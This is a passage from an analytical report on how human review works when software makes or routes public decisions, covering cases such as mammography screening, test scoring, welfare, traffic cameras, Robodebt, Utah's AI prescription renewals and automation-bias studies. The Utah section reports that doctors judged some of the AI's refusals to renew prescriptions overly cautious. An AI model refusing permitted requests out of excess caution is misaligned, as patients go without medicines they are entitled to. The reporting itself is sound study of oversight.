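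In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of the labels, and 83.6% of the unflagged labels were right, compared with 69.6% overall. About two-thirds of the wrong labels would therefore have gone to a reviewer. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged labels were no more accurate than the rest. Fewer than 3% of the wrong labels could have reached a reviewer. About 31% of the unflagged labels were wrong, and at the costs used above, that error rate would justify reviewing all of them, even with the weak reviewer.

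Part of this may be due to a fault in how the software extracted the score. It took the score from a selected point in the model's text, which may fall before the final answer when the reasoning comes first. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, and no human reviewers took part. Still, a city could make the same mistake without noticing, because its overall accuracy would hardly change.

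Sending a person only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would not have solved the problem either. For 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders had chosen a different one, although the coders may have been wrong about some of those.

### Breast scans: one reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A meta-analysis that Lång (2023) cites suggests that the second reading finds about one extra cancer for every 2,300 people screened (0.44 per 1,000). These extra cancers matter, but finding each one takes a lot of reading. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the scans that most need a second reader.

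Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with either standard double reading or software. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk, and a second radiologist read only the scans that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025) lists the trial's four sites, all in southwest Sweden.

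According to *Augmentation or erosion*, an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women showed that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the gap was wider in the full trial, and that most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

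Finding more cancers does not prove the routing is safe, since a single reader might still miss cancers that a second would have spotted. Some of these would later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with double reading.

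This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that interval cancers fell. The researchers set out to show only that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The evidence on detection was firmer. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

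Risk scores miss some cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined scans from women who later developed interval cancers. Version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, gave its top score to only 45.0% of them. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single reader.

A second reader would not necessarily have helped. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening scans of 119 women in Switzerland with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in 37 (31%) and saw nothing in the other 69%, even in hindsight. For such scans d is close to zero, and more readings would mostly add cost and false alarms.

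A software update can also change which cases go to one reader and which go to two. Among cancers detected by screening, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% and a newer one to 93.5%. Here the update sends more cancers to two readers, but a screening service would have to check the effect of every update.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software to add human review. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. Any scan above a set risk score then went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A low score therefore can't reduce the number of radiologists who read a scan. But this approach doesn't save radiologists' time, which is the software's main attraction for a service short of them.

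### Texas essays and the answers nobody reads

Texas redesigned its state school test, STAAR, in 2023, with six to seven times more written answers than before. Officials estimated that having people mark them all would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In December 2023, the state introduced software to mark them. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the software marks every answer in English, and at least 25% then go to human scorers. Human scorers mark all the Spanish-language tests.

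Accounts differ on how many jobs this replaced. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and a need for fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The agency later told The Austin Chronicle that it had hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers, down from about 15,000.

Texas combines several rules to choose which test essays a person marks. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, people marked 29.2% of about 3.2 million essays in spring 2024. Of all essays, 9.0% were chosen at random, 3.7% because they had unusual features, and 16.5% because the scoring engine's confidence was low. The scorers' mark replaces the engine's. They don't see the engine's mark, so they can't simply approve it, which is a common way for human review to become a formality.

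Low confidence here means the bottom tenth of the engine's confidence scores. More than a tenth of answers went to people in total because the agency retrained the engine during marking and sent them every answer that either version flagged. Unlike the threshold derived above, this rule is a quota, so people see about a tenth of the answers to a question however well the engine marks it.

The ranking does help identify answers on which the engine and human scorers disagree. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% of the time in the low-confidence group. People also found the low-confidence answers harder to score, since two human scorers agreed on 78.9% of them, compared with 84.8% of the random sample. But many disagreements fall outside the low-confidence group. In the random sample of essays, the engine and the human scorers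 differed by at least two points out of six on the quality of ideas in 7% to 13% of cases, depending on the grade.

The engine gave about 10% of essays a zero, and no person read them. Most had fewer than nine words or consisted mainly of text copied from the passage or the question. In others, the student wrote nothing, refused to answer, or wrote mainly in Spanish. Almost 16% of third-graders' essays received these automatic zeros.

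Most of these essays probably deserved their zero. But the random sample seems to have skipped them too, since it was 9.0% of all essays, or a tenth of the essays left after the automatic zeros. If the copying rule wrongly gave a zero to a child who quoted heavily, this check would not reveal it.

The agency has better evidence about answers with many words that were not in the engine's training data. Expert scorers read these answers and gave 97% to 100% of them a zero, and the agency is considering no longer sending them to people. Weighing the few likely errors against the reading time saved, this is reasonable, provided that someone keeps reading a few of them.

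### How Massachusetts found its scoring error

Massachusetts relies more on the random check. According to the state education department's (DESE) public guide, *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, software gives the first mark to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people re-read 10% of them. Essays that the software can't score also go to a person. In grade 10, every essay gets one mark from the software and one from a person.

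In mid-July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' marks in the state test, the MCAS, did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, told Boston.com that one essay was off by one point and another by two. She re-marked a third from zero to six out of seven. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and re-marked the affected essays, about 1,400 out of 750,000. The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue and said it affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

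If the faulty marks were spread evenly, a 10% sample should have included about 140 of them, each with a human score beside it. They probably didn't stand out because 140 out of 75,000 marks is only about 0.2%, and people and scoring software often disagree even when nothing has gone wrong, as in Texas. The faulty marks would barely have changed the average agreement between human and software scores.

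Crocker-Roberge suggested that re-reading 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. But re-reading 20% would still have left about 1,120 of the faulty marks in place. A rule aimed at the error, such as sending every full-length essay marked zero to a person, might do more and would probably have caught the worst of the Lowell marks.

A form of review on objection worked here. Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report discrepancies before the scores become final. This teacher knew the pupils well enough to find a zero implausible.

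### Who can afford to object

Texas also lets districts and parents ask for a person to rescore a test, and charges $50 if the score doesn't change. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that by the end of July, districts and families had submitted roughly 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, under 1%. Scores rose in 28% of those, and in 35% of the 5,420 that Dallas submitted.

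These percentages are weaker evidence about the engine than they seem, because districts choose tests whose scores they expect to rise, and a re-mark can't lower a score. Human scorers also disagree with each other. In the 2024 essay sample, two people gave the same mark for ideas only 60% to 69% of the time, so a fresh human reading would raise a fair number of human marks too. When a Texas appeals court rejected a challenge from school districts in July 2025, it noted that a re-mark shows whether the machine and a person agreed, but not which was right.

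The third-grade results are harder to explain away. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. Selection and ordinary disagreement may account for some of this, but the changes are large enough to warrant re-marking a random sample of third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros.

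The scores can affect schools as well as pupils, because Texas uses them to grade schools. After Arlington's district asked for re-marks, 38 of its campuses received higher scores in December 2025, and some moved up a whole letter grade. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests submitted for re-marking received higher scores, and seven pupils who had failed English turned out to have passed. The district had taken on the risk of paying the fees. The principal, Ben Jones, said that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to risk $50 on a re-mark.

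## What happens when staff stop deciding each case

Since Texas began using software to score its tests, most of the English essays that still reach a human scorer are ones the software flagged as unusual or scored with low confidence. Officials' work changes in a similar way when software takes over their routine decisions. Some write the rules, some handle the exceptions and some answer complaints. The effect on residents depends partly on what officials had been doing in the ordinary cases, and an agency may not learn what that was until they stop doing it.

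### Trelleborg's social-assistance robot

In 2017 Trelleborg, a municipality of about 45,000 people on Sweden's south coast, began to automate decisions on social assistance, the country's last-resort income support. People apply month by month, so many applications come from households the municipality already knows. Trelleborg used robotic process automation, software that followed fixed steps in existing computer systems, much as a clerk would, and did not learn from data. It opened the application, looked up the household's income and other benefits, applied the rules and recorded a decision.

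Caseworkers kept first-time applications, which need a fuller investigation, and cases the rules did not fit. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, reported in 2020 that the number of caseworkers had fallen from 11 to 3. The municipality also said that far fewer people were receiving assistance. The drop in recipients is hard to attribute to the robot, because Trelleborg had also started steering applicants towards work and training, and either this or a better job market could explain it.

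Practitioners estimated that the robot made about a third of the decisions, according to Putri and Syahrina's 2026 review of 21 studies, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*. The robot partly automated many others, but people often described the system as fully automated.

Some social workers objected strongly. When Kungsbacka, another Swedish municipality, set out to copy the model, 12 of its 16 caseworkers resigned, according to AlgorithmWatch. Research on similar Swedish systems gives their objection some support. Putri and Syahrina report that staff spent less time with applicants and had less chance to learn about their circumstances. In one municipality, job coaches took over some of the control, although they could not make the legal decisions that caseworkers make.

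A journalist asked for the robot's source code, and in 2020 a court held that the public's right of access to official documents covered it. Public access matters because the same code applies to every applicant, and one who appeals her own refusal may never discover that a rule in the code is wrong.

The legal basis for automated municipal decisions in Sweden was uncertain for several years. The Administrative Procedure Act has allowed automated decisions since July 2018, but the Local Government Act let a municipal committee delegate its decisions only to people, such as its own members or employees. On the usual reading, an automated system could prepare a municipal decision but not make it. That gave municipalities a reason to have an employee click "approve" even when the click added nothing. An amendment to the Local Government Act has let committees automate decisions since July 2022.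 It removed a formal safeguard, along with one reason for nominal reviews.

### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Automation can also create new checking work. In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph drivers, and AI looks for people holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. Staff at the company that runs the cameras check each image the AI flags. If they agree that it may show an offence, two people at the state's revenue office review it and decide whether to issue a fine. A driver who disputes a fine can go to court.

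Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | n/a |
| Reviewed by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The first row counts assessments rather than photos because the AI can assess the same photo for both offences. The last row includes fines that the state later withdrew.

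The company's staff passed on only about one flag in 20, and the revenue office then dropped about 23,000 of the 137,000 cases it received. These reviewers change outcomes, since Queensland would have issued about 24 times as many fines if every flag had led to one, although in practice it would have set a stricter threshold for flagging. The auditors say the number of reviews is deliberately high while the AI's accuracy improves.

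Still, the company's staff handled an average of about 7,400 assessments a day, and their rejections don't show how often they wrongly let a flag through. The two further reviewers protect drivers against those mistakes. The system discards the 205.7 million assessments that the AI did not flag, and nobody has to review them first, but an error there usually means that an offender escapes a fine.

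The auditors were more worried about the department in charge than about the reviewers. The transport department audits the AI's results against human assessments every week and meets the company every quarter to review its performance. But it had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy requires, so it did not know whether it had found all the risks. It also had no complete list of the AI systems it used. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, told a committee that the policy had been in place for 12 months. The cameras predate the policy, which explains why there was no assessment when they were introduced, but not why there was still none a year after the policy took effect.

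The department accepted the recommendations. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the department planned to start using the state's risk-assessment framework by the end of 2025. It was also adding cameras under a contract extension worth A$27.4 million.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can go wrong when an agency removes a check without finding another way to do what the check did. Centrelink, the welfare agency, used the scheme to look for people it had supposedly overpaid.

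Centrelink had long compared the income people reported with the tax office's records. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate, because benefits depended on income in each fortnight and the tax office's figure could cover a whole year. An officer would ask the person about the difference and get payslips from the employer if necessary, and could then work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Officers could also notice simpler errors, such as the same wages being counted twice because one employer appeared under two names.

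Under Robodebt, the system sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they did not reply, or could not supply the details, the system divided the annual income evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the result. Centrelink no longer routinely asked employers for payslips, so people had to find their own, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. The early letters did not include the phone number of the team handling the cases.

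A simple case shows why this produced false debts. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, reporting everything correctly. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight in which she claimed, even though she earned nothing in those fortnights.

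The automated scheme's speed made the damage much worse. Centrelink had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its peak the scheme started about that many investigations in a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. But it also found failures that no reviewer of individual cases could have corrected. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful unless legislation changed, and the proposal that went to the Cabinet did not make this clear. The commission recommended a new legal framework for automated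 decisions, including a clear route to review and independent scrutiny of the rules and algorithms.

Keeping a person in the loop would not have been enough to fix Centrelink's scheme. In its first year, staff did much of the process by hand, and they used averaging too. An officer who checked the division and approved the debt would not have helped the woman in the example. She needed someone to obtain the payslips, or a rule that Centrelink could not claim a debt without them.

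Appeals did not correct the system either. From 2017, tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaged income did not prove them. The government did not appeal against those rulings, but it kept averaging income until November 2019. Staff and tribunals handling complaints could cancel one person's debt while the system went on sending the same letter to others.

### Utah withdraws the doctor in stages

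Utah is trying to remove a check more gradually. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it, but it cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. Eligible drugs include blood thinners and antidepressants, but not controlled substances.

The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent version, then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to one.

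Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the doctors' role shrinks:

- Phase one. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor still reviews every decision, but only afterwards.
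- Phase three. Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses the referred cases every quarter.

The biggest change comes after the 250th patient. From then on, a patient may have started taking the drug before a doctor reviews her case, so the review protects later patients more than it protects her.

Reports differ on the threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would be a much stronger test than 250 patients spread over roughly 190 drugs, which could leave many drugs with one case or none.

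Even with all drugs counted together, a review of 250 cases could easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error in one renewal in 1,000, and each patient renews one drug. The chance that the first 250 cases include at least one such error is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. Over the first two phases together, the chance is about 71%, and a doctor would still have to notice the error. In phase three, a dangerous renewal would have at least a 90% chance of going unreviewed, unless the patient or pharmacist raised a concern.

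The results so far all come from phase one. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in that phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI declined to approve the remaining 28%, which doctors thought was right in 69% of those cases and too cautious in the rest.

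This is encouraging, particularly because many of the disagreements were over excessive caution. But the 97% counts cases where either of two doctors agreed with the AI, and the doctors relied on information the AI had collected, so they might not have known about a symptom it failed to ask about. They also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

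The agreement's review plan lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with a second company, Legion, whose AI also renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short if the state counted agreement in the same way. Doctors also disagree with each other, so a human prescriber might struggle to reach 98%, but a fixed mark stops a company from arguing afterwards that whatever it scored was good enough.

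The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement late, called for the pilot's suspension in April. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable answer in April, but it will no longer apply when phase two begins. The American College of Physicians objects to the move to phase two, arguing that a routine request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. It wants a doctor to review each renewal at the time.

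The state has gone further in another pilot. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In all these arrangements, people keep the cases that the machine can't handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, yet leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and little support for doing them.

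Automation also takes away the practice that these tasks require. Skills decline when people don't use them, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be out of practice when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running the plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

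Watching is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. If the computer decides faster than a person or weighs more factors, the person can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. As a final irony, Bainbridge noted that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

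Only some of this applies to a city office. A pilot may have seconds to take over, while a benefits official usually has days and can ask a colleague. But the loss of practice may be worse in casework, because an official learns what an unusual claim looks like by seeing hundreds of ordinary ones. Trelleborg's caseworkers still get some of this experience from first-time applications. Queensland's reviewers get plenty now, but as the AI improves they will see fewer images, and a larger share of them will show real offences. Utah's doctors can maintain their skills by treating other patients, as long as checking the AI does not become their whole job.

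Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular periods of manual control, or a simulator if that was impossible. A city could do something similar by sending officials a random sample of ordinary claims to decide without seeing the software's answer.

### Did endoscopists lose their skill?

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied what happened to doctors' unaided performance after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021.

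After introducing the AI, the centres did some colonoscopies with it and others without it. The researchers compared the unaided procedures from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

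This fits Bainbridge's prediction, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and no comparison group carried on without it over the same months. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

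With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. This makes explanations of this kind more plausible, because if the AI was helping at all, something else had probably changed, whether in the patients, the workload or the doctors themselves.

Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill, especially one who still does some procedures unaided. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, and that habit might be easier to reverse. The study did not follow them for long enough to show whether they recovered, and it included no trainees, who might never acquire the skill. The study gives cities a good reason to test staff without the software from time to time, but it is weak evidence of how much ability they will lose.

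### Where discretion has shrunk and where it has lasted

The effect on officials varies a good deal between services. Putri and Syahrina found that discretion had shrunk most in employment services, where offices sort jobseekers into standard categories. In Poland, staff could change the category the software assigned, but did so in fewer than 4% of cases. In Sweden's employment service, officials formally made the final decision, but the agency tightly restricted departures from the software's recommendation. Some officials there described themselves as operators of the system.

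Welfare officials had also lost some discretion, but they still handled appeals, conflicting records and unusual circumstances. In an American child-welfare agency, 80% of practitioners said an algorithm contradicted their expertise. Some caseworkers there kept control in a less legitimate way, by changing the scores they entered so that foster carers would be paid more.

Officials kept more control over decisions in services where someone must be able to justify them. In the Netherlands, software produces a risk score for illegal holiday lets, and an official decides whether to investigate. Dutch judges can ignore drafts prepared with the help of software. Police and security officials kept the most freedom, and strongly rejected becoming rubber stamps.

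The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Thirteen of the 21 studies concern welfare and public health, while policing and the courts have one each. The policing study concerns a national security system, not officers on patrol. The type of service also doesn't fully explain how much discretion staff keep. Employment staff in Portugal kept a great deal, unlike those in Poland, partly because the Portuguese software was immature and used data from 2009 and 2010, which gave staff good reason not to trust it.

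*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) argues that AI moves discretion between levels of government instead of simply removing it. The paper is mainly conceptual, but one example shows how a public body can leave decisions with its staff. In the Spanish region of Valencia, software flags possible irregularities in public contracts, and civil servants use the alerts as a starting point and decide what to do. The paper also cites Dutch research on subsidies in which the computer recorded officials' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An agency that keeps such records could lose most of its officials' judgment without any change appearing in its files.

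Staff who keep their discretion can still make poor decisions. In the Dutch court study, paralegals who were free to overrule the software predicted the judge's decision correctly 48% of the time with it and 67% of the time without it.

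## How officials respond to a machine's advice

The effect of a machine's advice varies. Dutch paralegals predicted judges' decisions less well with software than without it, but child-protection teams in Colorado made better decisions once they could see a risk score. In one American study, most of the bail judges did worse when they departed from the risk score.

Some of these differences come from what researchers chose to compare. An official who uses software may do better than the same official alone but worse than the software alone. A city deciding whether to buy software needs to know how officials perform with and without it, while one deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know how the software would perform unreviewed, which is information few field studies can provide.

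Officials can make different mistakes in using a machine's advice. Automation bias leads them to accept too much of it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than their own judgment. Selective adherence means following it when it fits their existing views and ignoring it otherwise.

### When a person and a machine together beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

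People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows both patterns. It used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

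| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Some arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose every case has two possible answers and the machine gets a share *a* of them right. A reviewer overrides a share *r* of its answers, and a share *q* of those overrides are correct. Each correct override fixes an error and each incorrect one creates an error, so the final accuracy is

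a + rq − r(1 − q) = a + r(2q − 1)

The reviewer therefore improves on the machine only if more than half of the overrides are correct. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by four percentage points. If participants overrode a fifth of the AI's answers, 40% of their overrides would have been correct, compared with 27% if they had chosen which answers to override at random. Their overrides still introduced more errors than they fixed.

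Officials find it harder to improve on software's decisions as the software becomes more accurate. If a machine is right 95% of the time, random overrides would be correct 5% of the time, but more than 50% must be correct to reduce errors. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong payment, an official who overturns refusals reduces overall harm when more than one in 11 of those overrides is correct.

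Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They found a similar pattern, in which people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

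Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this division of work may not have caused the improvement. It is a plausible explanation, though, because a person who does a separate part of the work doesn't have to guess when the machine is wrong.

These averages give cities reason for caution, but they don't predict how a city's own officials will perform. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, and accuracy on test cases doesn't measure whether someone heard a tenant's explanation.

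### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would filter out discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received money that tripled in value and chose how much of it to pay back.

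The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" version left both out. 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third the generic one. Those with the generic version knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

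The professionals were no less likely to follow the software's advice. Even when either version graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The advice still changed who they chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, so human oversight did not stop the AI's bias from affecting their choices.

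The professionals were paid according to how well the applicants they chose had done. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software, whichever version they had. Those with AI earned no more than those without it.

The payments complicate this result because they rewarded good predictions, not fairness. In the researchers' tests, the generic version was about 92% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one, so someone who overrode the generic version to avoid discriminating would probably have lost money. But people did not override the generic version more often than the fair one, as they would have if many had been trying to avoid discriminating.

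The experiment also gave reviewers less information than caseworkers usually have. They saw only the facts about each applicant that the software used, and could not call anyone.

### Advice that fits what people already think

The best-known test of automation bias among public officials comes from the Netherlands. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read about teachers whose contracts were under review and saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

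In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence that people do not defer more to machines than to experts, but they may still defer too much to both. The result also does not rule out automation bias elsewhere. Observers of London's early live facial recognition trials found that officers tended to presume a match was right.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. The pattern was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert.

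The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk-scoring system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but professional training or reluctance to look prejudiced in a survey could also explain the result. The teachers were fictional, so the study could not test whether anyone had improved on the prediction.

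The Commission's experiment gives some evidence of selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the generic software more often when its preferences matched theirs. But people's own preferences affected their choices about as much without AI as with it. On that evidence, software leaves people's biases about as strong as they were.

Reviewers' preferences may affect overall results even when they override only a few recommendations. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers a job centre where policymakers choose an algorithm to pursue a social goal, such as lower unemployment among women, and caseworkers make the final decisions. In a simulation using a standard dataset, reviewers who could change only a limited share of the recommendations could still shift the overall results significantly.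 No real caseworkers took part, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County's first year with its screening tool, the software entered zeros for parts of some families' histories, which produced faulty scores. The error gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice when a machine is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, across 11,802 reports to the child-protection hotline.

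Screeners often recognized when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Staff investigated families whose correct score made investigation the default at about the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool mistakenly displayed the default to investigate, they still investigated 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all cases displayed with that default. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain this.

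The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners were responding to real need. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency provided services in more than half of those whose score was understated and in 15% of the rest.

Staff clearly improved on the faulty scores. The study doesn't show that they would improve on correct scores, because it mostly used the correct score as its standard. They also had advantages that a city might lose over time. They could look up the records the software had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

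### Allegheny's racial gap

Staff in Allegheny County also investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than if they had followed the tool alone. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran an earlier study with corrected data from the county. For cases where staff had a choice, they compared the staff's decisions with a rule of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk.

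| Decision | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

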